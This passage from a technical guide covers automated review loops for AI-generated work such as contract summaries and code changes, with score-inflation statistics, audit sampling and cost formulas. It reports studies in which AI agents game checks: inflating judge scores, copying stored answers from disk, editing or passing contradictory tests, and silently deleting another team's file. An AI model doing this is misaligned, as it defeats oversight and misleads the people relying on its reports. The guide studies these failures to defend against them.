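The system should take the option with the lowest expected loss. With A = 20 and R = 4, it accepts outputs with w above 0.95, rejects those with w below 0.25 and checks everything in between. A verifier that often gives scores near 0 or 1 saves the most checking, because few outputs fall in the middle. A verifier that gave every output the same score, equal to the average chance of being right, would be accurate in this sense but useless for deciding which outputs to accept, reject or check.

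Builders rarely know whether the scores are accurate, so Kiyani and colleagues designed a method that starts with rough thresholds and adjusts them after each strong check. The builder sets one limit on the share of wrong outputs that the weak verifier may accept on its own, and another on the share of right outputs it may reject. One test used the same value for both limits and had a model solve small Sudoku puzzles one number at a time.

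| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The 1% setting achieved nearly the full benefit with 46% fewer strong checks. The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH benchmark problems, where the policy reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. The weak verifier separated right from wrong answers less clearly on these problems, giving them average scores of 0.64 and 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

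These results are a best case because the strong check had access to the correct answers. A company would have to use a larger model or a lawyer instead, and either would miss some errors. The cheap verifier was DeepSeek-Chat, which is not a small model, so a small one might send more cases to the strong check.

The method also has to send a few randomly chosen clear cases to the strong check. Otherwise, it could accept a growing number of errors without any sign that its threshold was too low. These checks work like the random audits described later, except that their results are also used to adjust the thresholds.

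The limits apply to the average over all outputs. A verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of faulty summaries of standard agreements and 20% of faulty summaries of long negotiated contracts could stay within a 5% limit if most of the faulty summaries were of standard agreements. A company with both kinds should set a separate threshold for each if it can run enough strong checks to adjust them.

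## How the score can rise while quality does not

A loop's score can rise without the output improving for three main reasons. The loop may keep a version that scored high by chance. It may push the text towards traits the judge consistently overrates, such as confident wording. When the metric is a program, the generator may pass without doing the task that the check is meant to test.

For a judge's score, a simple sum separates chance from consistent error:

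```
score = quality + bias + noise
```

A judge's score is the sum of the text's quality, the judge's bias and random noise. The noise changes each time the judge scores the same text, while the bias stays the same for a given text but can differ between texts. The loop selects versions by their total score, so the version it keeps tends to be high in quality, bias and noise.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a judge with the same bias toward every text still ranks outputs in order of their true quality, although it may let weak outputs past a fixed pass mark. Bias is dangerous when a revision can increase it. The code judge in Wahi's field report had this kind of bias. It gave high marks to tidy programs that would crash, and a generator can tidy a program without fixing it.

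### Keeping the luckiest version

Suppose a loop produces ten versions of a summary, all with a true quality of 3.5, and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.77 points. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version therefore records a score of about 4.27 for a summary no better than the first draft.

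| Versions scored | Average excess of the best score over true quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

In practice some versions are better than others, and then part of the best version's lead is real. If true quality varies between versions with standard deviation σ_q and the noise has standard deviation σ_e, the real share of the lead is on average

```
σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)
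```

for normally distributed quality and noise. If both are 0.5, the best of ten versions leads by about 1.09 points, and half of that is real. If the versions differ in quality by only 0.1, the lead is still about 0.78 points, but only 0.03 of it is real. Late rounds, in which the generator changes a few words at a time, are closer to the second case.

As discussed under stopping rules, scoring the chosen version again removes the effect of a lucky first score, but the bias remains because the same judge will overrate the same text again.

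### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on this problem. It used 23 college application essays that people had written before AI writing tools were common. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran for five rounds. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other.

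The researchers then paid 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities to mark the essays by the same rubric. Three raters marked each essay, and no rater saw more than one essay from the same sequence of revisions. The raters therefore didn't know what the earlier criticism had been and couldn't give a version credit for responding to it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks then rose well above the raters' marks and levelled off, while the raters' marks fell in the last round.

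Pan and colleagues also had a separate copy of the judge mark each essay without the preceding conversation. Its marks stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could mark these essays roughly as people did, and the inflation came from judging them within the conversation.

In one of the GPT-3.5 sequences, an essay's score for details rose although the text changed little. The essay describes a student's struggle to lead a choral speaking team. The judge gave the original a 5 and criticised its lack of vivid sensory description. The author mostly paraphrased it, and the judge gave the new version an 8 and praised its vivid sensory descriptions. The author then changed some more words and added two sentences about leadership, and the score rose to 9. When the author returned that version unchanged, the score dropped to 7.

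The researchers suggest that because the two copies are the same model, they exploit the same shortcuts and drift towards text that both misjudge. But the separate judge was also the same model, and it did not give the late essays inflated marks. The results fit better with the explanation suggested earlier for the story loop's scores, that a judge may give credit for an attempt to follow its own advice.

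The gap between the judge's marks and the human ones also depended on how much conversation the author and the judge shared. Each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations. The marks diverged when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and diverged further with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. This is strange, since a judge that saw three rounds had more history than one that saw a single round. With 23 essays in each combination, the test could also have missed a real gap. The result from the separate judge is more useful to builders, because it suggests scoring every version in a fresh session without earlier drafts or criticism.

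The effect was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose in the later ones, so the two did not move in opposite directions.

Conventions was the only item on which both GPT-3.5's marks and the human marks kept rising. On the others, the human marks stopped rising after one round or fell. Grammar and punctuation have fairly fixed rules, which leave a judge less room for error than a quality like depth. A loop with a mixed rubric can therefore make real progress on one item while its marks on the rest rise without any improvement in quality.

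### What newer models have shown

More recent work has found the same gap on tasks with known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems. The same model then judged the programs by reading them, and Zhou used hidden tests to check which ones worked.

| Program chosen | Judge accepts it | It passes the hidden tests |
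|---|---|---|
| One of the 16 at random | about 47% | 27% |
| The judge's choice from all 16 | about 88% | 29% |

Nobody trained the model or revised a program in this experiment, so selection alone produced a large false gain. Part of that gain must be luck, as in the example of the ten summaries. But a judge with 8 billion parameters, choosing from the same programs, still overstated the pass rate by 38 points.

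Zhou also trained models to produce answers that a judge would accept. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school arithmetic problems without extended reasoning and learned from its own verdicts on its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the training, an increase that chance cannot explain.

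The amount by which a pass rate can overstate accuracy has a limit. With p as the share of right outputs, and β and f as the verifier's blind-spot and false-alarm rates,

```
pass rate − p = (1 − p)β − pf
```

The pass rate can overstate accuracy by at most 1 − p, where p is the share of summaries that are right. If 95% are right, the gap is at most 5 points, even with a poor reviewer. A strong generator therefore leaves less room for false gains, as well as for real ones. In Zhou's experiments, the gap was 74 points for the model that could not reason at length and 9 points for a version that could, which started with 84% of its answers right.

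The wording of the judge's task made a large difference. After the training, a judge instructed to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible both times. On the programming problems, the same change cut the larger judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23, but it made the smallest judge worse because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

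The method needs a judge that can do the task itself and an answer that the judge can compare exactly. Only parts of a contract summary can be compared this way. For example, the reviewer could write down the notice period from the contract before checking the one in the summary.

### Papers rewritten for automated reviewers

Scientific papers are closer to long business documents, because neither has an answer key. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) used 984 papers submitted to language technology conferences. For ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, scored it from 1 to 5, and edited it in response. Another call to the same model checked that each edit was of a permitted type and matched the paper's text. As a control, the model repeatedly scored the unedited paper.

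| What the editor could do | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Edit, with no rule for or against deeper changes | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Make cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Change anything, including inventing results | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Scores rose for 36% of the papers after cosmetic edits, but they also rose for 27% in the control condition, which had no edits. In the control condition, about as many scores rose (267) as fell (277), as random variation would produce, whereas with cosmetic edits 354 rose and 220 fell. The edits therefore had a real but small effect on the scores, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected (0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13).

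The study compared only the first score with the last. If it had kept the best score from each run, as many loops do, random variation would have looked like steady improvement, because no score in the control condition could have fallen and at least 27% would still have risen.

Repeated reviews confirmed that the scores were unstable. Four open-weight models reviewed every paper three times with the same prompt. For 40.5% of papers, at least one of the three scores differed from the others, and for 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart. Yet measures averaged over all the papers hardly changed from run to run. A company that tracks only the average score of its summaries would not see how unreliable the individual scores were.

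Allowing the editor to invent results helped less than Hatzel and colleagues expected, raising scores significantly only for rejected papers. The editor rarely used this permission and mostly added methodological detail, so the result is only weak evidence that fabrication fails to impress an automated reviewer. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model reluctant to invent results, or that the new material contradicted the rest of the paper and lowered its score. The percentages for this condition also fit a set of 660 papers exactly, not 984, so the other rows may cover different papers.

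Hatzel and colleagues did not have human reviewers read the edited papers. They call this the best experiment for the question, but virtually impossible to run. Their results show that the scores changed, but not whether the papers got better.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found larger gains with a single rewrite. They gave a model the full text of a paper and an automated review of it, then asked for an improved version. This cost about $0.25 per paper. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale.

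This rise is unlikely to be due to luck, because the average covers every paper, including those whose scores fell, so random variation mostly cancels out. A model's preference for its own writing doesn't fully explain the rise either. GPT models did all the rewriting, and scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rose more often than they fell, though by less than those from GPT reviewers.

Several differences may explain why the two studies disagree. Baumann and colleagues used stronger models and let them rewrite the whole paper. Hatzel and colleagues also argue that the earlier prompt allowed substantial changes. When they tested a version without the instructions that might encourage such changes, the effect was not significant by their strict standard (second row of the table). Part of the larger gain may therefore have come from changes to more than the wording.

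Baumann and colleagues counted words in the rewritten papers rather than having people score them, and found that the rewriting mostly added hedges such as "may" and emphasis such as "robust". The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support. A loop that did this to a contract summary could raise the reviewer's score while making the summary less accurate.

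### Learning the judge's vocabulary

Loops that revise a prompt can exploit a bias more efficiently, because one successful change affects every later output. Wahi's system for reviewing contracts used a judge to decide whether an agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain key terms, and the optimising model rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not become more precise at finding defects.

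Nobody had told the optimising model about the judge's preference. The loop kept changes that raised the pass rate, and adding vocabulary raised it more easily than improving the analysis would have.

However, the first figure may have been too low. In another of Wahi's cases, the same kind of judge failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase, so some of the new passes may have been good explanations that the judge had wrongly rejected. There were also few cases, and none of the suites Wahi lists has a number of cases that could produce both percentages, so the exact size of the jump isn't reliable.

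The system revealed the false gain because it scored whether the agent had found the right problem separately from how the agent had explained it. A single combined score would have made the rise in one part look like general progress. The parser and label failures described earlier also raised scores falsely, but they were faults in the components around the judge. In this case those components worked as intended, and the loop raised the score by exploiting the judge.

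### Passing a check without doing the task

Confident wording doesn't affect the result of a program that tests code, and the program usually gives the same result each time. But a generator can sometimes pass the tests without doing what the user asked.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. It altered the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions over the tests. A solution that followed the instructions would fail, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks in large software projects and 54% of another, but only 2.9% of a set of short, self-contained problems.

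Repeated attempts made cheating more common. Averaged over all the models, letting an agent see its failures and try again raised the pass rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory tasks and from 80% to 83% on the ordinary versions. If 10% of a company's tests contradicted its instructions and the same rates applied, feedback would add about 2.7 ordinary passes and 0.5 false ones per 100 tasks. The loop would still be worthwhile, but nearly 4 of the 100 tasks would end in a false pass.

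Some models' rates fell sharply when agents could stop and ask for human intervention. GPT-5's fell from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an older OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A loop that accepts only a passing result gives the generator no way to report that the task is impossible or the test is wrong. The contract pipeline could provide a way by accepting "the contract does not state a renewal date" as an entry.

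These rates come from 2025 models and from tasks that no agent could complete honestly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often current agents cheat on what the company describes as ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

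| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than false passes. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

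Models differ so much that the choice of generator can matter more than the design of the loop. The cheating rates of two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so knowing the developer isn't enough to judge a model. The figures don't predict how often a model will cheat in a particular pipeline, since that depends on the tasks and the checks. But a company that runs a model from the bottom of the table against automatic tests should expect a noticeable share of its passes to be false until it has evidence otherwise.

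### How revision differs from training

This problem appeared earlier in work on training models against an automatic score. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as training against a reward model continued, the reward model's score kept rising, while an independent measure of quality first improved and then declined. Wahi notes that later research also found other patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline, so an imperfect score doesn't always produce this curve.

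In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on school arithmetic. The model served as its own evaluator, without an answer key, and its reward depended on how likely it was to answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with the true answers. When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and no longer addressed the problem.

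Adding three evaluators from other developers smoothed the reward but didn't prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true answer in 1% of cases largely prevented it.

The same judge therefore produced a large real gain and later a false one. The reward did not show when the change happened, and only the comparison with the true answers revealed it.

Revision is less exposed to this failure than training is in one respect. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a shortcut that works on one problem becomes more likely on all later ones. A loop that revises contract summaries starts each contract with the same model, so a misleading phrase that earns a high score on one summary has no effect on the next. This no longer holds if the loop also revises a shared prompt, as in Wahi's system.

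Choosing among independent drafts is limited further, because the generator would have written each of them anyway. Picking one of *n* drafts can make a given text at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single draft. If 1 draft in 1,000 contains an error that the judge scores especially highly, at most 1 in 100 selected drafts will contain it when each is selected from ten.

Revision in response to criticism has no such limit, because the criticism becomes part of the next prompt, and even a short instruction can change what a model writes. The judge's bias can then influence the text directly. In the essay experiment, the scores diverged from human judgement within five rounds, even though the weights did not change.

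Having true answers for 1% of cases doesn't help revision the way it helps training, where those cases change how the model behaves on all the others. In a revision loop, a lawyer who corrects 1% of the summaries improves only those summaries. The corrections are still useful for measuring how far the reviewer's scores can be trusted.

### Separating real gains from false ones

Some score gains reflect real improvements in quality. In the essay experiment, people confirmed that the grammar had improved. Blinded readers in the study by Nguyen and colleagues preferred the revised summaries, mainly for their coverage. The mathematics loops described earlier produced more correct answers when checked against an answer key that the loops had no access to.

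Baumann and colleagues consider the same reply for scientific papers, that automated rewriting makes them better and so they deserve higher scores. They accept that AI can improve readability and grammar, but answer that the changes in their experiment were purely textual, came without new experiments and served the automated reviewer's preferences.

This answer is convincing about the science, which rewording cannot improve. But the papers may still have become easier to read, and human reviewers grade readability too. The disagreement is partly about what the score should measure, which a builder has to decide before collecting data. If the purchasing department needs correct dates and obligations, making a sentence clearer doesn't help when it gives the wrong notice period.

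The measurement that separates real gains from false ones is a comparison of the same outputs before and after the loop, using a held-out measure. For contract summaries, lawyers could mark both versions by the reviewer's rubric without knowing which came first. Each lawyer should see only one version of a given summary, as in the essay experiment. Asking the reviewer to score both versions again, each in a fresh session, shows where a false gain comes from. The results might look like this:

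| Who scored the two versions | Average rise |
|---|---|
| The reviewer, during the loop | 0.8 |
| The same reviewer, in fresh sessions | 0.5 |
| Lawyers, without knowing the order | 0.2 |

Here 0.3 points of the recorded rise disappear when the reviewer starts afresh, so they came from lucky scores or from the earlier conversation. Another 0.3 points remain in the reviewer's scores but do not appear in the lawyers', which indicates that the revisions exploited a bias in the reviewer. The remaining 0.2 points are the best estimate of the real gain. The subtraction works only if the lawyers and the reviewer use the scale the same way, so the builder should check that they give similar marks to a sample of unrevised drafts. Counting facts, such as how many notice periods are right, is safer where possible.

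A control run without edits, like the one in *Review Arcade*, costs less because it needs no lawyers. The loop sends the same draft back to the reviewer each time and applies its usual rule for choosing a version. Because the draft never changes, a rise in the recorded score cannot reflect better quality. If the normal loop gains 0.8 points and the control gains 0.6, most of the apparent improvement occurs without any revision.

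A second automated judge is a weaker substitute for the lawyers. If its scores don't rise, the builder has good reason to doubt the gain, but if they do, the two judges may share the bias. In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, a panel of judges from three model families accepted an answer only if all three agreed, and it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training.

For code, the equivalent is to run extra tests that are withheld from the generator and cover the original request more fully. If the pass rate on the loop's own tests rises from 70% to 90% while the rate on the extra tests stays at 65%, the loop has improved the code only on its own tests. The next section explains how to keep the extra tests separate from the loop.

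The comparison also needs enough outputs. If the difference between the lawyers' marks for the two versions of a summary has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a company needs about 125 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real average gain of 0.2 points. With 30 pairs, the gain would have to be about 0.4 points for the company to have the same chance of detecting it.

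## Checks that replace human review

A loop that runs without human review still needs at least one measure of quality from outside the loop, not just the automated reviewer's own figures. One cheap verifier put the error rate near 3% when it was actually 14% or more, because it was mostly rechecking outputs it had already accepted.

### Where an outside measure can come from

One check is to test the pipeline on a set of labelled items that the loop never sees. Lawyers could record the correct notice periods, renewal terms and liability caps for fifty contracts, and the company could run the pipeline on those contracts after every change of prompt or model. The scores become less reliable if the company also uses them to choose between prompts. If ten prompts are each 80% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the highest of their ten scores on the fifty contracts will be about 88% on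 average. The set also becomes less representative as the company signs new kinds of agreement.

An executable check counts as an outside measure only if the generator can't alter it. Otherwise, a coding agent with access to a project's files could edit the tests along with the code. Osmani describes a Claude Code command, `/ship`, that opens a proposed change and works through the reviews. The command doesn't commit changes to the files that set rules for Claude or to the folder that holds GitHub's settings, so a person has to commit those. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that determines how many people must approve a change. The tool reads its policy from the main version of the code, so a proposed change can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

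The third source is later events, such as engineers undoing a faulty change, customers complaining, or staff correcting a record. Companies often collect this information already, but it arrives late and covers only errors that someone notices. The fourth source is human review of a random sample of released outputs. This takes staff time, but reviewers judge current outputs on current inputs, by the standard the company cares about.

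### Wahi's safeguards

Many of the metric failures described earlier come from Wahi's field report, and Wahi built five safeguards in response. The safeguards protect a loop that revises a prompt, but most also suit a loop that revises outputs.

Each test runs in an isolated workspace with no tools and no files from earlier runs. Before Wahi introduced this rule, agents listed their working directory, opened stored results and copied the expected answer. These runs scored 100% on all six affected suites, where isolated runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. Isolation also caused four cases to time out, because one prompt told the agent to read a reference file first and the agent kept trying to do so without tools. A correction placed below that instruction fixed two of the cases, and a firmer version placed above it fixed all four.

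The models that diagnose failures, draft changes and grade those changes only receive and return text. A separate controller has the tools, selects each model's input and applies the accepted changes. Because the models have no file access, they can't search for the answers or rewrite the scoring program.

Before the grading model sees a change, the controller applies four fixed tests. It rejects any change that

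- adds more than one example,
- makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the diagnosing model has called for a restructuring),
- tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands, or
- breaks the prompt's format or alters the output it has to produce.

The grading model's approval cannot override these rejections. The drafting model writes its changes to win that approval, but persuasive wording doesn't change the number of examples counted. The fixed tests have to agree with the models' instructions. They didn't in Wahi's system, where the instructions allowed four edits and three examples, so the controller could reject a change that followed them exactly.

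The controller also splits the test cases into two fixed parts before the first revision. The models see only the larger part, and the controller reads a single number from the held-out part, its overall pass rate. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases (nine more passes) and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases (two more). Wahi considers this the one result that supports a claim of general improvement. But rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case, so two extra passes are weak evidence. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, and the smallest suites had none.

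The fifth safeguard is a planted case that agents can pass only by copying the stored answer. Wahi found the idea by accident in a suite of 47 contract cases, where one stored answer called a full stop in a standard introduction a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so the agents that gave it must have copied it. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

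A company could detect copying by storing a renewal date that appears nowhere in the contract and raising an alarm if that date turns up in a summary. The planted date should not count towards the score that guides the loop, because a model optimising that score might write a rule just to pass the check. The check misses an agent that copies other stored answers but not the planted one.

### What the safeguards stopped

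Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions in about fifty iterations across the ten suites.

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell once the change was applied | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| A run passed the planted case | 1 |

The grading model had approved all six of the reverted changes, and all six had passed the fixed tests. One of them cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the drop showed up only when the cases were run. In a loop that revises outputs, the equivalent mistake is to accept a revision because its description sounds right, without checking the revised text against the source.

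Not all of the 13 were automatic stops, since a person had to find the placeholder rubric. The count also excludes any problems the safeguards missed. Measuring how often they miss problems requires independently checking the changes that got through.

Wahi lists three failures as open because no fixed rule prevents them. In one, a clause contained both an illegal 36-month initial term and a stray semicolon. The agent reported the term, and the judge failed the agent for not reporting the semicolon. In another, the judge rejected correct explanations because they were worded differently from the stored one.

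Retries are another weakness, because the drafting model gets up to three attempts and sees the objections to its earlier ones. A change that passes on the third attempt may be an improvement, or it may only suit the grader. The scan for forbidden instructions is also limited, because it finds only the phrasings on its list.

### How many released outputs to audit

If a share e of released outputs is wrong, the chance that an audit of n randomly chosen outputs finds no errors is

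```
(1 − e)^n
```

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean audit leaves plausible, which is about 3/n.

| Outputs audited, no errors found | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of a clean audit if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | above 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | above 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | above 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | above 0.3% | 0.004% |

A small audit is enough to reveal a high error rate. If the true rate is 14%, the lowest value in the cheap-verifier study, the chance of finding no errors in 30 outputs is about 1%. A few hours of reading would have contradicted the pipeline's own figure of 3%. Showing that errors are rare requires checking many more outputs, and even one error weakens the result. With one error in 100 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7%, and with three errors it could be as high as 7.6%.

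These figures assume that the auditor notices every error. If a lawyer catches only 60% of wrong summaries, a clean audit of 100 rules out error rates above about 5%, not 3%.

The audit sample must include outputs that the loop accepted, because those are the ones people use. Staff tend to look at rejections and complaints instead. Suppose a reviewer rejects 100 of 1,000 summaries and all 100 turn out to be wrong. Someone who read only those 100 would find no mistakes by the reviewer, but the other 900 could contain no errors or 300 errors. The audit should also include some rejected outputs to measure how much good work the loop sends back.

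A company can audit risky outputs more heavily if it then weights each group's error rate by that group's share of all outputs. Suppose long negotiated contracts make up 10% of the total, and a lawyer finds 6 errors in 100 of their summaries and 1 error in 100 summaries of standard agreements. The overall estimate is 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.5%.

An audit applies only to the pipeline that produced the sample, so a new model or prompt requires a new sample. Reading a few outputs every week helps catch unannounced changes. If the error rate jumped to 14%, a sample of 20 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error in the first week, and a sample of five would have a 53% chance.

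### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

In October 2026, Osmani, Lunt and Wang described how the Claude Code team at Anthropic uses machines to do most of its code reading. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and the team wants most changes to merge into the main version with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Each proposed change must then pass a set of automated tests. It also goes through the bug search and voting described earlier and a separate security review. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. A model classifies the change's risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. A merge queue then reruns the tests with the change applied to the latest version of the code.

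Merged changes still roll out in stages. The team puts them behind a switch that it can turn off quickly. Anthropic's staff use them first, followed by users on the early release channel and then those on the stable channel. The author and an engineer on call watch for problems and either fix them or restore the earlier version.

Some changes always need human review. paddo lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the tests, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as human approval. The programmer Simon Willison reports that people still review critical changes by hand, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product.

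The team also tests the reviewer. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model that doesn't raise its score on those cases. A builder who copies this should hold some incidents back from tuning, because a reviewer tuned on every known incident may do worse on a new one.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have grown. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%. These figures come from the company's account of its own product, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the review process from other causes, such as better models or smaller changes.

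Two other companies report similar results and give more detail about the comparison. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a model that sorts changes to the web-hosting company's code into high and low risk. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review, and 2 of the 513 that colleagues chose to review. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about one time in five, so the comparison can't show which group was safer. It does put the revert rate of the unreviewed changes below about 0.6%.

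Vercel also found that the human review it replaced was often superficial. More than half of approvals came with no comments. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had marked as high risk and a person had then approved. The model can also miss risks, since it marks 8% of security changes as low risk. Fixed rules catch some of these by sending any change that touches protected files, or 100 or more files, to a person.

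*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 535,000 changes that went through automated review. These changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Much of this difference arises because the system selects low-risk changes. In one example, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so the flagged group would have 13.5 times the incident rate of the rest before any review. Adams and colleagues say that their figures are not causal estimates.

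### What reverts fail to capture

A revert rate counts only the faults that someone noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from earlier in 2026 that show how much this measure can miss.

| Change | Released | Corrected | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
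| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The deletion bug got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Users' complaints led the company to the problems, but at first it couldn't distinguish these complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. The instruction to write shorter replies had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance.

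During those weeks, all three changes would have counted as successes in a revert rate. The deletion bug might never have counted as a revert, since the company fixed it in a new version, which is not necessarily a revert. A team can also lower its revert rate by splitting its work into smaller changes, which increases the number of changes without making the product more reliable.

Reverts also don't measure what people no longer learn about the code when they stop reading it. Osmani, Lunt and Wang name shared understanding of the code as the second purpose of review, and InfoQ reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code.

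For contract summaries, the nearest equivalent of a revert is a correction by the purchasing department. If a summary omits a renewal clause, the department may not correct it until the contract has renewed, up to a year later, and perhaps not even then. A low correction rate in the first few months would therefore be almost no evidence that the summaries include renewal clauses, and the company would have to rely on audits.

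### When to release, check further, ask a person or stop

A builder can start by running the loop without acting on its decisions. Vercel's model labelled changes silently for about three weeks while the company compared the labels with its own judgement. Anthropic offers an "observe mode" for the same purpose. The trial also exposes mistakes in the settings, such as a combination that lets Claude approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

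The choice for each kind of output then depends on the cost of an error. Let e be the highest error rate that the latest audit leaves plausible, and L the average loss from one released error. A check that costs k and catches a share s of the errors is worth running if

```
L > k / (e · s)
```

Suppose we estimate the error rate e at 3% after a clean audit of 100 summaries. A stronger model costs $1 per summary and catches 60% of the errors. A lawyer costs $50 per summary and catches 90% of the errors the model misses. If L is the loss from each uncaught error, the stronger model is worth its cost when L is above 1/(0.03 × 0.6), or about $56. Adding the lawyer is worth the cost when L is above 50/(0.03 × 0.4 × 0.9), or about $4,600.

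| Average loss from one error | What to do with an accepted summary |
|---|---|
| Below $56 | Release it automatically |
| $56 to $4,600 | Send it to the stronger check |
| Above $4,600 | Use the stronger check, then a lawyer |

The example ignores false alarms and the resources that corrections use. An audit of 300 items that found no errors would lower e to 1% and triple both limits, so more auditing allows more automatic release.

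The loss L depends heavily on whether someone can undo the error in time. If staff always open the contract itself before giving notice, a wrong notice period in the summary wastes a few minutes. If a program sends termination notices straight from the database, the same error could bind the company for another year. The second use needs a lawyer to check the summary even if the reviewer gives it full marks. If nobody can reverse an error, human review should be a fixed requirement that no score or risk model can override. The automatic updater on the Claude Code team's list is an example, because a broken updater could keep its own fix from reaching users.

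A builder can also make errors easier to reverse. Meta's system merges an approved automated change only after a waiting period, during which a person can still reject it. It also limits how many changes each automated source can merge in a day, and a source qualifies only after 60 days without an incident and with few reverts. A daily limit reduces the number of errors that accumulate before an audit detects a problem. At a 14% error rate, a pipeline that releases 1,000 summaries a week adds 140 wrong ones to the database each week, while one limited to 200 a week adds 28.

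The conditions for switching the loop off should be in writing before the first release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the results. Vercel decided to end its trial if reverts exceeded three times their normal rate of 1.7%, if rollbacks tripled, or if engineers turned against it. For contract summaries, the conditions could be

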